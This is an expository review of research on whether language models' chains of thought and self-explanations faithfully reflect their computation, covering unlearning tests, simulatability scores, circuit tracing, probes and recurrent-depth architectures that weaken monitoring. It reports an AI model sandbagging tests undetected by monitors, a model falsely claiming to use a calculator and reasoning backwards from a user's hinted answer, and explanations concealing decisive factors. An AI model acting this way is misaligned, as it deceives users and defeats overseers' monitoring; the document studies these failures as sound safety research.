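If a model wrote "beta blockers lower the heart rate", deleting that sentence from the prompt leaves the fact in its weights, where the model can still use it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore changed the weights in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025).

They split a chain of thought into sentences. For each sentence they took a fresh copy of the model and trained it briefly to make that sentence's content words less likely. A follow-up, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), writes the quantity that this training minimises as

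L = (2/β) × E[log(1 + (p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x))^β)]

Here y is the sentence to unlearn, x is the text before it, p_new and p_old are the probabilities from the altered and original models, E is an average and β is a constant. L falls as the altered model becomes less likely to write the sentence. A second term keeps the model's predictions steady on sentences from other questions. The altered model then answers the question without writing any reasoning. If unlearning any one sentence changes the answer, Tutek and colleagues count the chain of thought as faithful.

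They compared unlearning with inserting mistakes on four small models and four sets of questions. Depending on the model and the set, unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the questions, and inserted mistakes changed it for 16% to 65%. Unlearning had the larger effect in 12 of the 16 combinations, but inserted mistakes sometimes had a much larger effect. With Phi-3 on one set, for example, unlearning changed 22% of answers and mistakes changed 50%.

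Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, because a model that can reach an answer in several ways can lose one of them and still give the same answer. But the figures could also be too high. Unlearning a sentence changed about 0.5% to 5% of the answers to other questions in the same set, and each chain of thought has several sentences. If unlearning each sentence has a 3% chance of changing the answer by accident, the chance that at least one of five sentences does so is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%.

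The method also tests something different from what Lanham and colleagues tested. It includes only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, which excludes cases where writing the reasoning changed the answer. It can show that the text describes knowledge the model also uses when it writes nothing. For the heart patient, that would be evidence that the model associates chest pain with its diagnosis, even if the sentence about chest pain came too late to affect the answer.

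Readers are poor at guessing which sentences affect the model's answer. Tutek and colleagues asked people to rate how well individual sentences supported the answer, using a sample of 100. The correlation between these ratings and the effect of unlearning the sentences was only 0.15, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

### Steps that look important and steps that are

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of steps without altering the text or the weights. They stopped the model at each step and let it finish from there 50 times. The importance of a step a, added to the text so far s, is

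A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the chance of reaching the original final answer before the step and Q(s, a) is the chance after it. Reinforcement learning uses the same quantity under the name *advantage*.

In one response to a competition geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that both read like routine self-checking. The first was that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94% because the model had found a wrong sign.

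Such jumps are rare. For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, only 1.8% of steps on the main test set clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out these steps from the text, but did not test human readers. The best judge scored only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the measurement noise. Training models for this task helped, but mainly with responses that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important in wrong responses, compared with 8% to 16% in correct ones. This may be partly because wrong responses often go wrong when the model states its answer, which is easy to spot.

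A step can be necessary even if its advantage is zero. Suppose a model adds up a long column of numbers and never makes a mistake. Each line of working is essential, but writing it barely changes the chance of a correct answer, which was already near 100% because the model was always going to write that line. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, using a logical formula as their example.

Du and colleagues found that when Qwen3-1.7B could think at length, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it started. But each rerun let the model write out the rest of its reasoning, so a high chance of success at the start shows only that the model reliably reaches the right answer. Testing whether it already has the answer requires asking for it immediately, as Lanham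 and colleagues did, or looking for it in the activations.

### Scoring faithfulness and efficiency together

Reasoning models often write a lot of text that doesn't contribute to their answers. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, November 2026) proposed scoring this waste alongside faithfulness. A language model first identifies which earlier steps logically support each later one. The researchers then compare the reasoning model's predictions for each step when it sees no earlier steps, only the supporting ones, or all of them.

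If seeing the supporting steps changes the predictions, the map accounts for that influence, which they call D₂. If seeing the remaining steps changes the predictions further, the map does not account for it, and they call this D₁. Added up over the whole response, these give

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

inefficiency = influence on steps that never lead to the answer / (D₁ + D₂)

To test the first score, they told a Qwen model that an expert agreed with its original answer and instructed it not to mention this. The unfaithfulness of the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of maths problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a second. Asking the model to avoid redundant reasoning cut its inefficiency on the first set from 36% to 18%. Neither score consistently predicted whether answers were correct. Removing the inefficient steps changed accuracy by no more than half a point in eight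 of ten comparisons.

Training for faithfulness worked less well. On the first set, a smaller model's overall unfaithfulness was 17.3% before training. It rose to 19.8% with ordinary training on correct responses, 19.7% with a version meant to improve faithfulness, and 18.3% with a version that targeted both scores.

Another limitation is that the scores measure only the influence of earlier steps and hold the question fixed. A model could decide on "disease" from the peak heart rate in the patient's record, then write an argument about chest pain, and still get a low unfaithfulness score as long as each sentence of the argument followed from the ones before.

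### Problems that one pass cannot solve

For some problems, the design of the network gives a reason to expect the text to do real work. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have already computed. Suppose a network has 100 layers, each of which can do one operation of a certain kind, and a problem needs 1,000 of these operations, each on the result of the one before. One pass through the network can do at most 100 of them. But if the network writes down an intermediate result, the next pass starts again at the first layer with that result as an input. The longest possible chain of operations is then

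layers × (written tokens + 1)

so this problem needs at least nine written tokens before the answer. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the text to the working that people jot down for a hard maths problem. Dots are no use for this purpose. They give the network more positions to compute at, but they don't carry a result back to the first layer.

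METR's finding that models almost always showed their working when a clue was too hard to use in their heads fits this argument. But the argument doesn't apply to the many problems that models can solve in one pass, including the heart diagnosis. In Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5.5 without written reasoning correctly answered half of the questions that took people about three minutes. For frontier models, that length of time has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

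Even when a problem needs written steps, the argument requires only that the text carry the intermediate results in a form the model can use. The model doesn't have to say why it chose those steps or use words in their usual sense. For example, a model could learn in training to write "moderate risk" to keep track of a patient's age while working out a diagnosis. The text would be a cause of the answer, but a cardiologist would still misread it.

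Editing the text also cannot settle whether a particular line was needed. A capable model can correct an inserted error without mentioning it, which makes the text look less important than it is. Tutek and colleagues point out that a model may instead follow the error when it would otherwise have reasoned internally. In that case, the text looks more important than it was.

### Recurrent depth

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with a technique that would make it reveal less of its thinking. With this technique, called *recurrent depth* or a looped transformer, the network runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token, feeding the activations back in without turning them into text.

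If the 100-layer network runs 50 of its layers four times, one pass performs 250 layers' worth of operations in sequence, so the 1,000-step problem needs three written tokens instead of nine. A loop can also pass on much more information than a token can. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while the activations that a loop passes on are a list of thousands of numbers.

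The limit on unwritten reasoning therefore rises by an amount that depends on the number of loops, but it does not disappear. A forum post, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, guesses that Astra has three or four loops. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used the technique for only part of the model. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka described the accounts of Astra's architecture as rumours.

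Much of the worry is about later models. The same post describes an academic model, Huginn, that could use 64 loops after training mostly with fewer. The post argues that a company could train a model cheaply with few loops and increase the number afterwards, although nobody knows whether a large number is practical. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, made a similar point in a comment quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Shlegeris did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but feared that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence until monitoring was useless. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with contributors from several AI companies, had already warned that readable reasoning might be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

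OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, confirms that the model is harder to monitor but does not mention its recurrent architecture. It states that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This inference depends on the serial argument, so every extra loop would weaken it.

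In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that "some architectural changes" and lower perplexity both improve reasoning without written steps. Lower perplexity means that the model predicts text better after its initial training. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. If OpenAI and draganover are right, removing the loops would slow the loss of readable reasoning but not stop it, because ordinary progress in language models consists of better prediction.

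The effect of loops is at least easy to calculate. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how many operations a model can do in sequence without writing anything readable. A company could calculate it from the model's design before training. The measure shows how much hidden reasoning a design allows but not how well a model uses that capacity, so Redwood Research recommends also testing what models can do without a chain of thought.

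## Testing whether an explanation predicts what the model does next

When an explanation is in prose, simulatability is used in place of fidelity. The test checks only whether an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's answers, so it works no matter how much of its reasoning the model leaves unwritten. But some of those predictions would have been right without any explanation, and others are right only because the explanation states the answer.

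### Explanations that give away the answer

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had an observer predict a model's answer to the same question the explanation was about. An explanation that ends "so the patient has heart disease" gives the observer the answer but reveals nothing about how the model decided. This problem, known in the paper as *leakage*, is common. Human-written explanations gave away the answer for about 97% of the sentence pairs in e-SNLI and about 85% of a set of commonsense questions.

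To correct for leakage, Hase and colleagues first compute a gain for each question:

gain = [right with the question and the explanation] − [right with the question alone]

Each bracket is 1 if the observer predicts the model's answer and 0 otherwise. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can name the answer from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is then

LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others)

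Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the model's answer and raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 100%, while the other 10 don't leak it and lower accuracy from 60% to 50%. The overall gain is 17 points, but the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score weights the two groups equally, so it is only (20 − 10)/2, or 5 points.

The observer was a small language model trained for the job. One e-SNLI model chose its label first and then explained it. From its explanations, the observer predicted 99.97% of the labels correctly, yet the LAS was 4.3 points, about the same as for human explanations. A version that wrote its explanations without seeing the label scored −15.8, because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the observer. Such scores are fragile because leaking and non-leaking explanations get equal weight as groups, so if 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine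 half the score.

Crowd workers also rated the explanations. Their ratings depended more on whether an explanation leaked the answer than on whether it helped the observer, so a model trained to get high ratings could succeed by restating its answer.

### Asking about a different question

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defines *counterfactual simulatability* as how well a model's explanation of one answer lets a reader predict the model's answers to other, related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The test uses other questions because an explanation can't simply give away the answer to a question it wasn't written for.

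In one example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave a false impression of how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

In this test, a language model writes questions related to the explanation, people decide which answer the explanation implies for each, and the researchers put the questions to the original model. *Precision* is the share of implied answers that match the model's, so questions with no implied answer don't count. A second score, *generality*, measures how varied the remaining questions are, since an explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question isn't much use.

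On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Writing the explanation before the answer made no clear difference, even though an explanation can influence the answer only if it comes first. Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.02 or less), while different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38.

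These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how well people would have guessed with no explanation. Some of the questions also tested what readers knew about the model beyond its explanation. In one case, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea compared their weights, and the new question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a reader has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

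### How much the explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, brought back the comparison with no explanation and kept the new questions. In both conditions, the observer sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question. *Normalised simulatability gain* (NSG) is

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

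If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the NSG is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the observer's errors. A rise from 50% to 56% would give an NSG of only 0.12. A negative NSG means the explanations made the observer's predictions worse.

The new questions came from real records. For each heart patient, the researchers looked for others in the same data who differed in no more than two features. They wanted to avoid the impossible cases that changing one detail at a time can create. When they tried Matton and colleagues' method on breast cancer records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

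They tested 18 models, including the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven data sets. Three were medical, three concerned income, bank customers and employees who might quit, and the last consisted of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, acted as observers. This selection shows the range:

| Model | Observers' accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG | Cases where all five observers were wrong despite the explanation |
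|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped predict the answers of every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest. The models diagnosed only 48% to 61% of the heart patients correctly, but NSG, like fidelity, is based only on agreement with the model's answers.

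Part of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too many changes in a model's answers. When a model had given the same answer to both questions, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a different one 39% of the time without explanations and 20% with them. The two strongest observers made this mistake less often and gained about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Their NSG was a little under a quarter, compared with about a third for the others. A cardiologist who already has a good sense of how the model behaves might gain even less. All five observers were language models, but Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with people as well, and the results also favoured explanations.

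### Explanations borrowed from another model

To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped, regardless of its source, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new saleswoman on a low salary would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 attributed this mainly to her short time at the company, and Sonnet 4.5 to the low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. In the second question, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five observers correctly predicted both models' second answers when they had each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

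Such clear cases must be unusual, because the average difference was small. Depending on the family, the NSG was 30% to 36% with a model's own explanations and 28% to 33% with borrowed ones, a difference of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The paper attributes this difference to privileged access, though this is disputed. Borrowed explanations still provided roughly 90% of the benefit, so most of what the observers learned didn't depend on a model having special information about itself. The models may weigh the evidence in similar ways, in which case one model's explanation is a fair description of another's behaviour.

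### The trolley problem with the genders swapped

In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly even with the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The label is a little strong, because the count can include cases that the observers would also have gotten wrong without the explanation.

In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women of the same professions who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, contrary to that explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 also cited a principle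 against taking active measures to cause harm, and broke it in the same way.

Each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain either reversal. Chance is less likely to explain both, especially since both models spared the women each time. Anyone who accepted the stated principle would have predicted the second answer wrongly and had no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

Explanations were generally least useful on these dilemmas, where the average NSG was 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was −30%. But the test is unfair to some honest answers. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily because it had to pick one, and only repeated runs could show whether that was true.

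Elsewhere, there was little sign that models systematically hid prejudice. On the income data, explanations were misleading more often when the second person's level of education differed, but not when their race, sex or age did. Individual cases can still be troubling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave a long explanation that mentioned neither race nor marital status. When the executive was Black and divorced, it predicted that she earned less. Both details changed at once, so either could have been responsible.

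Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78%, while the model's explanations achieved 36%.

### Running the model's own rule

A low score in these tests may mean the observer misread a good explanation. If the explanation is precise enough, a computer can apply it instead.

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, did this with a guessing game. GPT-4 saw sets of objects such as "medium blue rectangle", labelled to show which were "wudsy", an invented word. It had to state the rule it inferred and then label a new set. The researchers turned its stated rules into code, ran the code on the same objects and compared the results with GPT-4's labels.

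GPT-4's labels matched its stated rule 96.3% of the time when the true rule needed only "and", "or" and "not", and 95.5% of the time on a sample of harder rules, such as "same colour as another object". Its rules described its own behaviour much better than they described the game. Its final rule was equivalent to the true one in 15 of the 34 simpler games and in none of the 78 harder ones. When the true rule was "blue or small", for instance, it settled on small triangles and rectangles, which fitted only 70% of the labels it had seen.

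Loo and colleagues infer that the stated rule and the labels came from a common internal representation. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for the rule first, so GPT-4 could read the rule it had just written and apply it. Asking for a rule also lowered GPT-4's accuracy over the last quarter of each game, from 98.7% to 93.4% with the simpler rules and from 73.7% to 68.7% with the harder ones. The stated rules may therefore be better evidence of how GPT-4 labels objects after writing a rule than of how it labels them when it isn't asked for one. Comparing the stated rules with labels from a separate run without the request would help to settle this.

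### Trying the edit that should change the answer

A model can also explain its answer by naming a change to the input that would reverse it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested this on film reviews and e-SNLI in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. A model classifies a text, edits it as little as possible to try to reverse its own answer, and then classifies the edited text in a fresh conversation. For example, it might change "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The edit succeeds if the model then classifies the new review as positive.

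The test covered ten models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The share of edits that flipped the model's answer ranged from 3% to about 96%, and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. In one variant, the models first listed the words responsible for their answer and then edited only those. This usually moved the edits closer to the words that human annotators had marked as important, but it didn't consistently make them more likely to flip the answer. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, the explanations became more plausible, as the share of edits that fell on marked words rose from 43% to 60%, but less faithful, as the share that flipped the answer fell from 92% to 82%.

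A successful flip is fairly weak evidence that a model can predict its own behavior, because turning a bad review into a glowing one would change almost any classifier's answer. A better test is whether the model can identify the smallest change that would flip its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, using inputs so simple that they could run each model on every possible one. Their heart-disease dataset had 1,936 patients, covering every combination of sex and a range of ages, blood pressures and cholesterol levels. For any patient, they could look up the smallest change that would reverse the model's answer.

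OpenAI's o3 always managed to reverse its answer. On heart disease, however, its edits overshot the necessary change by an average of half the data's full range, and about a third went to the highest or lowest values available. When asked for the smallest change that would work, o3 made much smaller edits, but only about 40% reversed the answer. Across all seven models, the same request cut success on a similar income task from 97% to 36%. A patient with a blood pressure of 135 might hear that the model would have predicted low risk at 110, which could be true but still poor advice if 130 would have been enough.

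These models were from 2025 or earlier. In the tests with known boundaries, more capable models were not clearly better at finding the smallest edit. The trend with size in Kalyvas and colleagues' results might suggest that newer models would more often produce an edit that works, but it doesn't show whether they would find the smallest one.

### Prediction without the mechanism

An explanation can pass all these tests and still be wrong about how the model works. For example, the explanation "The model subtracts the second number from the first" predicts every subtraction that Llama 3 8B gets right, but the model reaches its answers by adding up many weak heuristics.

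The usual reply is that people need explanations in order to predict what a model will do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose stated rule is to refuse a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The rule would be silly, but a user who knew it could tell which harmless requests the model would refuse and which dangerous ones it would let through. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, go further and define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, leaving out internal computation.

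In one of their cases, Gemma 3 27B kept misstating the range of a small function that generates random numbers. A second model, acting as an investigator, proposed that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", might be causing the errors. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors from 26 in 30 attempts to 1 in 30. A programmer can use that finding without knowing anything about Gemma's neurons. Karvonen and colleagues also gave observers three tools that read a model's activations, but none improved their predictions of what such edits would do. For now, examining a model's mechanism may help less with prediction than a good hypothesis about its behaviour.

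The reply works well for a doctor whose patients resemble those in the test, but it is weaker for unfamiliar patients. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the NSG was lower when the second patient differed from the first in more features.

NSG is also an average, as the paper acknowledges, so it can't guarantee anything about the worst case. If a model ignored chest pain in one patient in a thousand because of an odd detail in the record, explanations that never mentioned the detail would score almost as well as those that did. The hospital would discover the problem only if its tests happened to include such a patient, or if it could check the explanation against the model's computation.

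## Comparing the written explanation with the internal computation

Behavioural tests cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same answers. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also compare its written explanation with what it computed. They first have to put the computation into readable terms, which can introduce mistakes. Some trace the features that led to an output, while others train classifiers to detect a particular piece of information in the activations.

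### Tracing features to an output

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have first worked out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a six-step method for investigating such questions.

1. Train a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so this network uses features instead. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and helps to reproduce the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. Training penalises both errors and the number of active features, so only about a hundred are active on each token. The version for Haiku has 30 million features in total.
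2. Run one prompt through the features. Add back whatever error remains at each layer, and reuse the attention weights that the original model computed. The result, called a *local replacement model*, gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.
3. Work out how much each active feature contributes to each later one, which is the first feature's activation times the weight between them. Draw the features and their contributions as a graph.
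4. Remove the parts that matter least. The default settings discard about nine tenths of the features and lose about a fifth of the behaviour the graph accounted for.
5. Label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
6. Suppress a group in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Haiku. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". A weaker path also leads directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer.

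The last step matters because the local replacement model is a surrogate. It has perfect fidelity on its one prompt only because the researchers added the errors back, so this fidelity is not evidence that it works the way the original does. Some of the suppression results are also guaranteed by the experiment's design, which holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

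### How the model adds 36 and 59

Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly, and the graph shows two main paths to the answer. One path estimates the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "the sum is near 92". The other path uses only the last digits, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5". The answer, 95, is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This resembles the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models.

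When asked how it got 95, the model said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before. The model's explanation is partly right, because the 6 and the 9 determine the last digit, but the graph contains no carried 1.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. That result does not rule out carrying, because a child who misread 36 as 39 would also get 98. The better evidence against carrying is that the "near 92" features stayed mostly intact. In column addition, the tens depend on what the units carry over, so disturbing the units should disturb the tens as well. It is unclear why suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, since adding 6 to 6 should have given 92.

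The last-digit feature is also active outside arithmetic problems. It helps the model predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model in effect adds 36 to 1959 and gets 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This makes it more likely that they labelled the feature correctly.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever weight adjustments produced correct sums.

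### One faithful chain of thought and two unfaithful ones

The same paper traces three passages that Haiku wrote before its final answer. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64 and wrote 0.8. The graph shows it computing the square root of 64, so the written step matches the internal one.

In the second case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it had no obvious way to compute. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph and concluded that the model was probably guessing, but they could not rule out a calculation that their method had missed.

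The third problem used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have calculated a final answer of 4 by hand. The model would next multiply the cosine by 5. In the graph, features for "4" and "5" lead to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and the model wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine. It had worked backwards from the user's answer to a cosine that would produce it. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8.

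The researchers also varied the number the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the reasoning always ended at the suggested number. On the square-root problem, the model always found the right answer, with some second-guessing. This check doesn't require access to the activations, and it would be enough to show that the suggestion was driving the cosine answer. The tracing also shows how the model used the suggestion, which was to divide it by 5.

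### How much the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model was doing. Ameisen and colleagues measured part of what is missed in an 18-layer model by running the features without the error corrections. The features predicted the same next token as the original model 50% of the time, on a test that excluded the tokens the model was most confident about.

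Reusing the original attention weights also limits what the graph can explain. For the cosine problem, the graph shows what the model did with the user's 4 but not why the model attended to the 4, which is the more important question for anyone worried about flattery.

In one medical case, tracing the model's computation neither confirmed nor refuted its rationale. Haiku had to choose one question to ask a 45-year-old man with fatigue, mild breathlessness and ankles that swelled by evening. It chose to ask about chest pain, on the rationale that chest pain would point to a more acute heart condition than heart failure. In the graph, swelling and breathlessness activated features for heart failure, as a doctor would expect. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, were also active but received only weak input from any of the symptoms. The researchers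 could not tell whether the model was using chest pain to distinguish the two conditions.

The replacement can also be systematically wrong. Its training rewards using few features, which may favour a short route to the output over a longer one that the model takes. Lindsey and colleagues state that finding nothing dangerous with these methods would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe. Other groups can at least test the method now, since Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring features, describes versions for several small open models.

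### Probes, and information that goes unused

A probe is a much simpler tool, a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. In the most common kind, the probability of the property is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A researcher collects activations from many inputs, labels each input and checks the probe on inputs it has not seen.

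A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Suppose the heart-disease network relies only on peak heart rate. A probe on its hidden units could still predict whether a patient is over 60, because peak heart rate falls with age. Concluding from this that the network uses age would repeat the mistake of choosing rule set C over B. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that used probes to find many kinds of information in activations, and they warn that researchers still need to consider what the presence of information can show.

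### Predicting the effect of a hint before the model writes

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used probes to predict whether a hint would change a model's answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to three small models, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model seemed to have given already, or a tag marking one option as correct. For each question, they made a version of the hint for every option and compared the model's answers with the one it gave without a hint.

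One study focused mainly on cases where the model gave the hinted answer, either because the hint had changed its answer or because it would have given that answer anyway. For the expert and tag hints, the researchers removed any reasoning that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so the remaining reasoning rarely acknowledged the hint's influence. They then compared a probe with GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the question, the hint, the full reasoning and the answer.

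A probe that used only activations from before the first word of reasoning distinguished the two kinds of case about as well as GPT-5-nano did. A probe that used activations from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama.

In a harder test, the first probe had to distinguish answers the hint would change from all other answers, including those where the model would ignore the hint. It scored between 65% and 82%, meaning the chance that it ranks a random answer the hint would change above a random one it wouldn't. Guessing would score 50%.

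These results are a poor guide to what a stronger reader could do, and the researchers had deliberately removed the texts that would have been easiest for any reader. It is also unclear what the probe detects. A hint is more likely to change an answer the model was unsure of, so a probe could do fairly well by measuring uncertainty. Such a probe would give a useful warning without showing that the model had already settled on the hinted answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features cause the behaviour.

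In another experiment, the researchers trained probes to recover which option the hint had pointed to. At the end of the reasoning, the probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, and they remained accurate when the model had rejected the hint. The activations therefore contained information about the hint whether or not it decided the answer. For Qwen on one set of questions, probe accuracy was 99% at the start, fell close to the 25% expected from guessing in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

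### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked how early in a chain of thought the final answer becomes predictable. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on general-knowledge questions from MMLU-Redux and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to get the answer in three ways:

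- A probe predicted it from the activations so far. Ordinary probes on a single token did little better than chance, so this one learned which of the earlier tokens to give weight to.
- The model had to answer immediately, as in Lanham and colleagues' tests.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and named the answer it had reached, or replied that there was none yet.

On the general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the text revealed a choice. The researchers measured this by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose as the text went on. A difference near zero means the two rose together.

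| Model | General knowledge | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

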